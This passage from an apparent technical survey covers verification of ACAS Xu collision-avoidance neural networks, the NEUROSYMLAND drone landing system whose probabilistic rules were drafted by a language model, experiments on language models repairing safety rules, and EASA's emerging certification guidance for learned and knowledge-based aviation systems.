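The reported times add up to about ten days. The 35 networks that failed the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the system deliberately favours repeating its previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. As with the StarCraft squad, the specification did not quite match what people wanted. The counterexample after "weak left" was a real fault. It confirmed a disagreement with the table already seen in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

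Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact fractions would have been far too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledge that monitoring does not strictly guarantee the proofs are sound.

Solvers have since become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) shows that tools typically take between 1 and 30 seconds to check one property of one network. The ten properties are now a standard test in this annual competition for verification tools. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026), an example in a commercial package, shows users how to verify the whole set.

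*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first. This tool uses graphics processors to calculate limits on the values that each layer can produce, and it splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. Rounding still causes problems. In earlier years, a counterexample could count even if it broke the stated conditions by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another appeared to disprove it. The 2026 rules reject any counterexample whose input lies even slightly outside the permitted range.

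### Good decisions that lead to a collision

One of the properties proved with Reluplex requires a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The property covers only one decision and does not restrict the advice a second later, when the aircraft has moved and a different one of the 45 networks may be in use. A controller that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would therefore satisfy the property, but the aircraft would continue along almost the same line.

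Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They found that the networks led to collisions even when the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They first rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. After rounding, the networks have a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run them on every input instead of analysing their units. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, kept the positions in which a network would have given the advice that led to the collision, and then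 went back another second. If such a chain reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, it describes a complete flight from a safe start to a collision. If every chain ends before that distance, the rounded system is safe.

The program usually found a complete chain within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these flights with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided.

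In the most worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the path of a faster intruder approaching from behind, but the networks turned it back into that path. In another case, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause of the switch, because the two values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

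In a third case, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was slow and the aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. The second seems to address the cause more directly. Even if the intruder flew at the maximum of 1,200 feet per second and the drone at the minimum of 100, they would take more than 45 seconds to meet, and in that time the drone could fly 4,500 feet, nine times the distance that separates a miss from a collision.

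Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal assumptions. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. Almost all the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. In 150 million simulations with changing vertical separation, no drone flying faster than 343 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

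For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search took 32 minutes and found no collisions. This proves that the system is safe at those speeds, but only when its inputs are rounded. An engineer could make the proof apply in flight by rounding the inputs there too, though this would make the advice somewhat worse.

These results are consistent with the earlier simulations, in which the single large network had fewer collisions than the table, because a system can cause some collisions and still prevent more. The results also do not show that the networks are worse than the table, because Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table.

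A sequence of decisions can also be safe even when some of the individual decisions are questionable. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks for smaller drones, totaling 792 kilobytes. The networks' advice matched their table in 94.4% of situations, and in places a slight change in the input changed the advice when it should not have. Yet an analysis that included the aircraft's motion found no way to reach a collision, given its assumptions about that motion.

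### A property that does add up

Some properties of single decisions do guarantee a safe sequence, but they have to take the next decision into account. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) uses one such property, introduced in earlier work on the tables. An advisory is "safeable" if, after the aircraft has followed it for one step, a stronger or opposite advisory can still prevent a collision.

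Suppose the system gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists. If one exists at the start of the encounter, the first advisory leaves the aircraft in a position from which it can still escape. Each later advisory does the same until the intruder has passed. The controller that alternates between left and right would fail this test, because at some point its next turn would leave the aircraft unable to escape.

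Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the property, which matters for the whole encounter, on a simplified system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. They approximated the curved boundaries of the safe regions with straight lines so that Reluplex could handle them, and divided the problem into 42,032 queries. In 3,957 of these, about 9%, the solver found a network giving an advisory that was not safeable when a safeable one existed. Most of the cases that followed "clear of conflict" advice occurred about seven seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation.

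Tools for analysing a network together with the motion it controls are less advanced than tools for analysing single decisions. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed test problems of increasing difficulty because they thought existing tools could not verify ACAS Xu over its full range. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 control problems. One problem is a simplified vertical collision avoidance system whose nine networks have 100 hidden units each, a third as many as an ACAS Xu network. The researchers still describe reasoning about networks inside physical systems as a key challenge.

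### Keeping the part of the table that the networks get wrong

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues instead treat the table as correct and try to guarantee that the aircraft follows it. The networks approximate the table well in most places, so the aircraft needs to carry only the parts of the table where they may not.

Before the flight, engineers divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. The network passes in a box if every advisory it could give there is one that the table gives for that box. For example, if the table gives "weak left" at some corners and "strong left" at others, the network may give either. A fast tool, DeepPoly, checks all the boxes first. It overestimates the range of the network's possible outputs, so it can prove that the network passes in a box but not that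 it fails. Slower, exact solvers, including Reluplex, then check the undecided boxes. If a solver finds even one point where the network gives an advisory that isn't allowed, such as "clear of conflict" in the example, the box goes on a list.

During flight, a small program checks every second which box the aircraft is in. If the box is on the list, the advice comes from the stored part of the table. Otherwise it comes from a network.

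Damour and colleagues did this for aircraft at the same altitude, with the drone flying at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. This gave 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each set of networks, and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. They compared the original ACAS Xu networks with two new sets, which they trained on the entire table in a way that encouraged memorisation. Memorisation is usually a mistake, but it makes sense here because the aim was only to reproduce the table.

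Each listed box takes up 24 bytes, so its share of the total follows from the memory that the list needs.

| Networks | Memory for listed boxes | Listed boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 974 kB | About 40,600 | 13% |
| New, six layers of 50 units | 4.1 kB | About 170 | 0.06% |
| New, layers of 128 to 16 units | 4.0 kB | About 170 | 0.05% |

Better training therefore reduced the fallback to almost nothing. The 24 bytes for each box hold only its coordinates, but storing the advice for 170 boxes would add very little. Five networks with six layers of 50 units each, one network for each previous advisory, need about 270 kilobytes for their parameters. Damour and colleagues report 4 gigabytes for the full table and 150 megabytes for the original 45 networks. In slides about the project, Pagetti (2023) gives 3 megabytes for those networks, which fits their number of parameters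 much better.

The fixed speeds are the main limitation. Damour and colleagues argue that they are usually the worst case, because the advice is similar when aircraft fly more slowly. But most of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow drone and an intruder at about twice the speed assumed here. Covering all speeds at the same altitude would require 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the exact solvers would take about eight months on the same hardware. Dividing the work among many computers or using newer solvers would shorten this. If the same share of boxes failed, the list would take up less than 1 megabyte for the new networks and about 200 megabytes for the original ones, so whether the design is worthwhile would depend on the quality of the networks.

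The guarantee also covers only single decisions. In about 87% of the boxes, the table gives one advisory and the hybrid must give the same one. In the others, the network may give any of several. If a box contains both "strong left" and "strong right", the test allows the network to give one and then the other. Damour and colleagues plan to compare the hybrid with the table in simulated flights, but a backward search like Bak and Tran's would be a stricter test. A related paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, uses ACAS Xu to develop the arguments that a manufacturer might present to a regulator.

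### What a fallback needs

In a Simplex architecture, a monitor can switch from a capable but unverified controller to a simple, trusted fallback. The Safe Basal mode of the MiniMed 780G insulin pump is a similar fallback. The ACAS Xu hybrid is unusual because its fallback is the original table that the networks imitate, rather than a cruder controller. The networks' advantage is that they are smaller than the table.

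The pattern works only if the monitor is correct. In the hybrid, the monitor is a list of boxes, so it is correct only if the solvers found every deviation. Sensor errors can also mislead it. If an error in the measured distance puts the aircraft in the wrong box, the monitor may call a network when it should use the table. Engineers could allow for this by also listing every box within the sensors' margin of error of those already listed, which would make the fallback somewhat larger.

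The fallback must also take over early enough. If a drone flying at 438 feet per second meets an intruder head-on at 414, the drone needs 6.6 seconds to move 500 feet sideways, even when turning as sharply as the system allows. In that time, the two aircraft come about 5,600 feet closer. A monitor that switched only when they were 4,000 feet apart would therefore be too late for the fallback to prevent the collision. The ACAS Xu hybrid reduces this problem by switching according to the region rather than only after the network makes a dangerous decision.

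Finally, the fallback has to be safe, and optimisation does not guarantee that a table will be. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined a version of the table for airliners, which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold. For each advisory, they derived formulas for the intruder positions from which no collision is possible if the aircraft follows the advisory, and confirmed the formulas with a theorem prover. They then compared the formulas with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion combinations of its grid values.

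In 15.6 billion of these, or 2.4%, the table's advice could lead to a collision although another advisory would have been safe. This assumed that the pilot reacted immediately; with a three-second delay, the figure was 2.3%. Jeannin and colleagues included in the other 97.6% both the safe situations and those in which no advisory would have been safe.

The table's advice could create a danger. In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. They will meet horizontally in about 22 seconds. If the pilot does nothing, the two aircraft will cross altitudes before then and pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table instead advises "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at the assumed rate, the aircraft gains only another 155 feet, and the intruder passes 67 feet below it. The developers traced the fault mainly to how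 the table estimated horizontal timing, and began to correct it.

Many of the 15.6 billion cases are probably less serious than the count suggests. The analysis assumed the pilot would follow the same advisory for the rest of the encounter, but the real system could change the advisory a few seconds later. It also assumed that neither aircraft turned, and it left out the adjustments the system makes in flight, for example near the ground. The table was an early version for airliners, so the 2.4% does not apply to the ACAS Xu table. But both tables come from the same kind of optimisation, and a hybrid that reproduces a table exactly will include the table's mistakes.

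Jeannin and colleagues suggest several remedies, including an in-flight check that compares each advisory with the safe regions and replaces an unsafe advisory if a safe one is available. The check would not rely on the table being right, so it could catch unsafe advisories from a network, a table or a hybrid of the two. It would need an extra component in the aircraft and, for ACAS Xu, new formulas for horizontal turns. It would guarantee safety only as long as both aircraft behaved as the formulas assume.

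## Choosing a drone landing site with rules drafted by a language model

NEUROSYMLAND picks landing sites for drones using explicit rules, whereas in the ACAS Xu hybrid, neural networks give most of the advice and a table takes over where they are unreliable. In NEUROSYMLAND, a neural network identifies what is in the camera image, and a fixed program of if-then rules scores the possible sites. A language model drafted the rules and experts reviewed them before any flight, but no language model runs on the drone.

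Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSYMLAND*, tested the system in simulation and measured its speed on a computer small enough for a drone to carry. The system only chooses the site, and they have not yet tried it in real flight.

### From camera image to safety score

The network labels every pixel with a class such as grass, roof, water or person. Ordinary geometric code then groups the pixels into regions, estimates how large and flat each region is, and works out which regions touch, contain or lie near one another. This produces a graph with regions as nodes and their relations as links. Each fact in the graph has a number between 0 and 1.

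The rules are written in Scallop, a language for probabilistic logic programs, which draw conclusions from facts that may be uncertain. One of the landing rules is

`hazard(x) :- landable_area(x), water(y), near_to(x, y)`

The rule means that a landable area x is hazardous if it is near water y. Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in *Scallop*, tested this division of labour on a maze game, using a network only to recognise the pieces and rules to find the route. This system won 99.4% of test games after 50 training games, compared with 84.9% after 50,000 for a network that had to learn everything.

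In the first version of the landing system described in *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (Qian, Schroder and colleagues, 2025), one site, zone 65, is a patch of paving in a skateboard park. The rule about nearby people applies to it because the zone is paved, region 89 is a person, and the two are near each other. The program multiplies the numbers for these three facts to get 0.888. The paper gives only this product, but values of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.964, for example, would produce it. A similar rule about nearby obstacles gives 0.778, and the other hazard rules give 0.

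Each such chain of facts is a proof that the site is hazardous. If the proofs have weights w₁ to wₙ, the program combines them as

risk = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − wₙ), safety = 1 − risk.

For zone 65 the risk is 1 − 0.112 × 0.222 = 0.975, so the safety score is 0.025. A site is acceptable only if its score reaches a threshold that depends on the mission. A score of 0.025 would fall below any sensible threshold, yet a note in the paper calls zone 65 the chosen site. Either the note is wrong or the program does not follow the published formula.

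The product formula handles dangers better than the weighted average that kept the drone flying towards an obstacle. Averaging the eight hazard rules listed for zone 65 would give a risk of only 0.21, because six of them are at 0. With the product formula, the risk is never lower than the largest weight, so rules at 0 can't lower it. If the program is certain that a site is paved, and the facts "person" and "near" both have values of at least 0.9, the risk is at least 0.81.

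However, doubt about the ground can make a site look safer. Suppose a person is the only hazard near zone 65, and the network cannot tell whether the surface is paving or a roof, so the probability of "paved" drops from 0.97 to 0.5. The weight of the proof drops to 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.964 = 0.458, and the safety score rises from 0.11 to 0.54, although the person is still there. The published rules avoid this because, under the last rule, a site is safe only if it is landable and has no hazard, which has a probability of 0.5 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.964) = 0.04. The formula for the safety score omits the requirement that the site be landable, so it is misleading unless the program removes doubtful surfaces beforehand.

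To save time, the program uses only the strongest proofs, which can lower the estimated risk but never raise it. For example, twenty hazards with a weight of 0.1 each combine to give a risk of 0.88, but counting only three of them gives 0.27. Qian and colleagues do not report how many proofs the program keeps.

A site must also stay free of hazards over several frames, and its outline must remain stable. The program then ranks the remaining sites by a weighted sum suited to the mission. For example, if site P scores 0.9 for clearance and 0.3 for closeness to the drone, and site Q scores 0.5 and 0.9, then P wins by 0.78 to 0.58 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In an emergency the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and Q would win by 0.82 to 0.42. Applying minimum safety requirements before ranking also seemed the most defensible approach for job assignment. A high score on one criterion can make up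 for a low score on another only among sites that have already met those requirements.

### The chance of flat ground and the degree of flatness

A value of 0.7 for "the surface is flat" could be a probability or a fuzzy degree. As a probability, it means that about seven in ten such surfaces are flat. As a fuzzy degree, it describes how flat the surface is, and the slope may be known exactly. If "flat" falls steadily from 1 at a slope of 2 degrees to 0 at 12 degrees, a slope of 5 degrees is flat to degree 0.7. A drone that can stand on slopes of up to 8 degrees will land safely there every time. Better measurements would move the probability towards 0 or 1, but the degree would stay at 0.7.

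Multiplying probabilities is correct when the facts are independent, but many fuzzy systems take the smallest degree instead. Scallop can do either. With the example values for zone 65, taking the minimum gives the rule about people a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.888.

Multiplying a probability by a fuzzy degree can give very different sites the same score. Suppose "near" has degree 1 up to 10 metres and falls to 0 at 30 metres, as it does for the drone's speed. At one site, a person is certainly 20 metres away, so the rule gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. At another, a shape exactly where the drone would land has a 0.5 probability of being a person, so the rule gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Landing at the first site would leave a gap of 20 metres, while landing at the second would have a 0.5 probability of hitting someone.

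NEUROSYMLAND may contain this mistake. The value for "person" comes from the network, but the value for "near" comes from geometry. If the value for "near" is a degree of closeness, then 0.888 is a probability multiplied by a degree, and the result is neither a probability nor a degree. Qian and colleagues treat all the values as probabilities, but they do not publish the function that turns a distance into a value for "near". A clearer design would define "near" as within, say, 10 metres, and give it a probability only to account for error in measuring the distance.

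Even the network's own numbers may not be true probabilities. If they were, 95% of the regions it labels "person" with a value of 0.95 would contain a person. Qian and colleagues list this kind of calibration as future work.

### How the language model drafts the rules

OpenAI's o3, a language model released in 2025, drafted the rules. It received the permitted facts and relations, the current rules and labelled examples of landing scenes. The researchers ran each draft on scene graphs that experts had already checked, so any mistake had to come from the rules, not the network. The experts looked at which rules had fired and described in ordinary language what was wrong, for example that a distance limit was too strict. Their comments went into the next prompt. Qian and colleagues report that two rounds were usually enough for one version of the system.

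A language model can draft rules from a sentence such as "keep away from people", without the numerical score and many trials that a genetic algorithm needs. Experts can also correct the model in ordinary language. But it may write a plausible rule that is wrong or never applies.

The 13 example rules from the first version show why the review matters. Under one rule, a paved area is hazardous if it contains a person, dog, bicycle or car, but none of the 13 covers a person standing on grass. Two rules refer to "building" and "vegetation", which are not classes the network can report. Unless other parts of the program define these words, neither rule can fire. The full program may well fill these gaps, since the paper presents the 13 only as examples. The rules are short and use familiar words, so a reader can find such gaps in a few minutes, which would be impossible by reading a network's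 weights.

### Language models against genetic programming

Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of finding rules more directly in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*. They labelled 198 runs of a simulated lane-keeping controller as passes or failures. Genetic programming, an evolutionary search over formulas, had produced a rule for predicting when the controller would pass. The rule was wrong on 27 of the runs, an accuracy of 86%.

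They then asked eight language model versions to repair the rule. For each wrong prediction, they searched for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the outcome match the rule. The model received the original and changed cases and had to propose a small correction in a fixed grammar of comparisons joined by "and" and "or". A program tested each proposal on the labelled runs and returned it to the model if it contradicted other rules or failed to reduce the errors.

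None of the eight repaired rules made an error on the 198 runs. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same runs had been used to guide the repairs and choose which proposals to accept. The rules were not tested on new runs. The language models also started from the evolved rule and a list of its mistakes, while genetic programming was not run again with the same information. The study therefore shows that language models can repair an evolved rule to fit known data, but not that they find better rules than evolution does.

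The study's definition of errors may also have helped. A rule for predicting passes makes no prediction for runs that don't meet its conditions. If the error count leaves out those runs, a model can remove errors by narrowing the rule, and a rule that never applied would have no errors.

An example in the paper shows how a repaired rule can fit the data and still make little sense. The original rule predicts a pass if the car is moving and the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away. In one run the car fails at a distance of 4.2, but the search finds that it would pass at 4.0. The repaired rule therefore requires a distance below 4.1, which fits both cases but treats a shorter gap as safer.

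The researchers rated the repaired rules on a scale from 0 to 1. Validity is the share of conditions that experts considered justified by the data and the operating limits. The table shows six of the eight versions.

| Language model | Validity | Small changes | Correct format | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, normal | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
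| Gemini Flash | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek, deep thinking | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

GPT-5 Thinking reduced the rule to two conditions, either of which was enough: the first input is above 0, or the second is above 3. Other models added limits that the data did not support, such as changing "above 0" to "between 0 and 8". Gaaloul and colleagues warn that such a rule looks more cautious without being better founded. Gemini Pro added a third input and gave a well-organised reason for every addition. DeepSeek's deep-thinking version wrapped its rule in an extra list, which broke the required format.

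A parser can reject a badly formatted rule automatically, and newer models would probably make fewer such errors. Unjustified limits are harder to catch because they are correctly formatted and fit the known runs. The models' explanations are also a poor guide to whether a rule is valid. GPT-5 Thinking's rule was fully valid, but its explanation scored only 0.5. The explanation from DeepSeek's deep-thinking version scored 0.7, although half of the conditions in its rule were invalid. Gaaloul and colleagues propose searching for new simulated cases in which a repaired rule fails, which would test the rule rather than its explanation.

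### Results on 72 simulated scenes

Qian and colleagues tested NEUROSYMLAND on 72 scenes in AirSim, a drone simulator. A method succeeded if it chose a point inside an area that people had marked as safe. They compared it with four other methods:

- PEACE adapts the text prompts of an image model to find safe areas.
- SegOpticalFlow looks for safe ground using the apparent motion between frames.
- SafeUAV is a compact network that estimates depth and safe areas.
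- LLMExplain shows the image and the safety rules to a model that handles both pictures and text, which picks a site and gives a reason.

The researchers also tested a version of their system that used yes-or-no logic instead of probabilistic rules. Clearance is the distance in pixels from a successful site to the nearest obstacle.

| Method | Sites proposed | Correct | Wrong | Median clearance | Clearance at the 20th percentile |
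|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUROSYMLAND | 72 | 61 | 11 | 120 | 28 |
| Yes-or-no version | 71 | 58 | 13 | 105 | 41 |
| PEACE | 72 | 57 | 15 | 84 | 42 |
| SegOpticalFlow | 63 | 53 | 10 | 159 | 51 |
| SafeUAV | 72 | 47 | 25 | 74 | 18 |
| LLMExplain | 72 | 37 | 35 | 52 | 13 |

Letting a language model choose the site directly worked worst. In the skateboard park, LLMExplain justified its choice by describing an open grassy region, which did not match the scene. NEUROSYMLAND's explanation lists the facts and rules that produced the score, so it cannot differ from the calculation in this way.

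NEUROSYMLAND's lead over the closest methods is less certain. It beat the yes-or-no version by three scenes, and chance alone would produce a gap that large at least one time in four. The yes-or-no version's rules were also written by hand, so even a larger gap would not show whether the probabilities or the language model's drafts had made the difference.

The comparison with PEACE and SafeUAV may be somewhat unfair. Both mark safe areas rather than a single point, so the researchers used the centre of the largest area as the landing site. That centre can lie outside the safe area, for example in the water when the area is a lawn surrounding a pool.

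Counting only successes also treats a refusal to land the same as a wrong site. SegOpticalFlow proposed no site in nine scenes, but 16% of the sites it did propose were wrong, about the same as NEUROSYMLAND's 15%. For a drone with plenty of battery left, refusing is much better than landing in the wrong place. NEUROSYMLAND also left little room at some of its correct sites. A fifth of them were within 28 pixels of an obstacle, compared with a fifth within 42 pixels for PEACE, though NEUROSYMLAND may have succeeded in more cramped scenes.

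Each assessment took 1.04 seconds on the small computer, including 0.56 seconds to build the graph, 0.42 to run the network and only 0.02 to apply the rules. SafeUAV was about eight times faster, while PEACE and LLMExplain needed more memory than the computer had. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover about 3 metres between assessments, and waiting for several clear frames adds to the delay. The scenes contained few moving people or vehicles, so the tests provide little evidence of how much the delay matters.

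### Correct rules and wrong facts

NEUROSYMLAND proposed a site in every scene, so all 11 of its failures were wrong choices. Qian and colleagues attribute most of them to the network. In one scene, it labelled pipes as paving and the paving as gravel, and no method found a safe site. The rules can tolerate smaller errors. In another scene, the network labelled scattered patches of a paved area as water, and the program still chose a safe spot.

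In the first version of the system, the rules excluded roofs, but the network labelled a roof as ground, and the system chose to land on it. The three methods that Qian and colleagues compared it with also chose the roof. A list of the rules that fired would not reveal this error, because every rule worked correctly on the input it received.

Missing a person altogether has the same effect. If the network gives the person beside zone 65 a value of 0.02 instead of 0.95, the weight of the proof falls from 0.888 to 0.019. With no other hazards, the safety score is 0.98. The explanation is short, and an engineer would find nothing to question in it without also looking at the picture.

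As with the engine model, proofs about the rules would not help, because the guarantee of a risk of at least 0.81 applies only to people in the graph. Detecting the mistake requires evidence from outside the graph. Qian and colleagues suggest comparing several views or using depth and height measurements, which could show that a surface labelled as ground is several metres above its surroundings.

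### How much authority the system should have

In their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) use NEUROSYMLAND as an example of a system that should not have unconstrained authority over safety-critical behaviour. They warn that reasoning can be formally correct but rest on a wrong model of the world. Xi Zheng, the lead author, also helped to develop NEUROSYMLAND.

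They propose separating what a system is able to do from what it is permitted to do. The landing program would suggest a site, and a monitor in a Simplex architecture could reject the suggestion or switch to a fallback that hovers or abandons the landing. The parts of the system should also be able to report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful label as fact. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal, in which rising uncertainty can itself trigger a fallback or a request for human help.

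Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues apply the same caution to drafted rules. A language model may propose a rule, but the rule must pass an independent check before it is accepted. The researchers also distinguish between limits found by testing and limits that have been proved. If tests suggest that the landing program becomes unreliable below a certain level of confidence, that level is a sensible trigger for the monitor but not a guarantee.

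The agenda reports no experiment with such a monitor on NEUROSYMLAND. Building one would not be simple, because a monitor that read the same graph would also accept the roof as ground. It would need a separate measurement, such as height from a laser. Hovering is a good fallback when a site is in doubt and the battery is full, but a drone making an emergency landing because its battery is failing can hover only briefly before it has to land.

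## How European rules treat hybrid systems

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has long had rules for ordinary software, under which engineers trace every line of code to a written requirement. It has proposed rules for learned models, but it has only draft guidance for programs that reason from a knowledge base or combine such reasoning with a learned model. A landing adviser for rescue helicopters could be one such combination. A neural network would find people, vehicles, wires and water in the camera image. Expert rules would then reject unsuitable sites and rank the rest, and the pilot would see the best three with a short reason for each. The company that built it would need EASA's approval to fit it to helicopters in Europe.

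### Guidance, proposals and binding rules

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI concept paper, Issue 02 | 6 March 2024 | Guidance on machine learning |
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Law, with duties that start in stages |
| NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment | 10 November 2025 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
| AI concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
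| ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard | Due by 31 December 2026 | Draft |

A concept paper sets out what EASA expects to require in future. The latest one offers objectives that companies can already work towards, but EASA says it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters.

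The guidance can still become binding for a particular product. When existing specifications don't cover a feature of a design, EASA can add a special condition to the requirements for that design. It has written one for machine learning that requires the use of its first concept paper. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) records that certification projects were already using the concept papers this way.

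NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards general rules. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and knowledge-based and hybrid systems will follow later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that a second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation. This second step is large, because the EASA terms of reference for the whole task list regulations on air traffic management, aerodromes, crew licensing and drone traffic, among others.

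The proposed specifications would therefore cover the landing adviser's neural network but not a reasoning program that uses the network's output. The maker would have to agree with EASA on the evidence for that program, probably starting from the draft of Issue 03.

### When a set of rules counts as AI

When it opened the consultation, EASA (2026) announced that Issue 03 extends the framework to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches solve problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base, and include expert systems as well as search and optimisation methods. Hybrid AI is any mixture of these approaches.

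These categories do not cover every program with rules. As mefby explains, EASA distinguishes a knowledge-based system, in which a reasoning engine draws its own inferences, from a traditional program, in which people have written every rule into the code and can trace all of them.

A rule that rejects any site within 30 metres of a person is traditional software if a programmer codes it as a single comparison. A knowledge base might instead state that people are likely to be near a school during school hours, and that a site where people are likely to be nearby needs a ground crew. From these two statements, the engine infers that a field beside a school needs a ground crew at ten in the morning, although nobody wrote a rule about schools and ground crews. With hundreds of such statements, the people who wrote them can no longer foresee every conclusion.

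The distinction makes sense for large knowledge bases but is awkward for small ones. An engineer could run twenty rules through a reasoning engine or rewrite them as ordinary code that always gives the same answers. A pilot could not tell the two versions apart, but only the first would count as AI.

EASA treats reasoning systems separately on the grounds that they have too many possible inputs for anyone to check their behaviour exhaustively, but some rule bases are small enough to check this way. If the rules depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a computer can try them all in seconds. With 60 facts there are more than 10¹⁸, too many to try one by one, though a solver may still manage a proof. A solver proved properties of the StarCraft squad's fuzzy tree even though its inputs were continuous. Where such a proof is feasible, EASA would do well to ask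 for it instead of accepting tests on a sample.

Fuzzy systems are hard to classify as either traditional software or machine learning. The drone's four speed rules, as the designer wrote them, look like traditional software because a fixed formula determines every output. If an algorithm then tunes the rules on recorded flights, the system meets the definition of machine learning because its performance improves with data. The change of category makes sense, since people did not choose every number in the tuned system.

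### What the maker would have to show

The maker begins with what EASA calls trustworthiness analysis, which every applicant must carry out in full. This includes describing the system, assessing its safety, security and ethical risks, and deciding how much authority it has.

| Level | Who decides | The landing adviser at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI only gathers and analyses information, without contact with a user | It records terrain data in the background |
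| 1 | The person, with help from the AI | It shows the pilot three sites |
| 2 | The AI acts, but the person can override it at any time | It flies the approach while the pilot watches |
| 3 | The AI has full authority, with remote supervision or none | It lands an unmanned aircraft |

As described, the adviser is at Level 1 because the pilot chooses the site. NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, so a fully automatic version would be outside it for a second reason.

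The analysis also assigns a development assurance level, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more evidence EASA wants. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists the questions it suggests putting to applicants. Applied to the adviser, they come to roughly this:

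| Part | What the maker would have to show |
|---|---|
| Neural network | The training images represent the places and conditions of use, the labels are right, and the network works on new images and tolerates small disturbances |
| Expert rules | The knowledge is correct and covers the situations the adviser will meet |
| Reasoning engine | It draws the conclusions that follow from the rules, and draws them in time |
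| Whole adviser | It does its job within stated limits, including in abnormal and rare situations, and the evidence connects to the helicopter's safety assessment |
| Pilot's role | The pilot has the training, information and time to reject a bad suggestion |
| Service | The operator can detect falling performance, changed conditions, misuse and cyberattacks |

The second row comes from an idea in Issue 03 that mefby calls knowledge-based assurance. For ordinary software, the evidence is mainly about the code. For a learned model it is mainly about the data, and for a reasoning system mainly about the knowledge. The example rules published for NEUROSYMLAND had two problems that this kind of assurance could catch. None of the 13 rules covered a person standing on grass, and two referred to classes that the network could not report. Checking the reasoning engine's code would not have revealed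 either problem.

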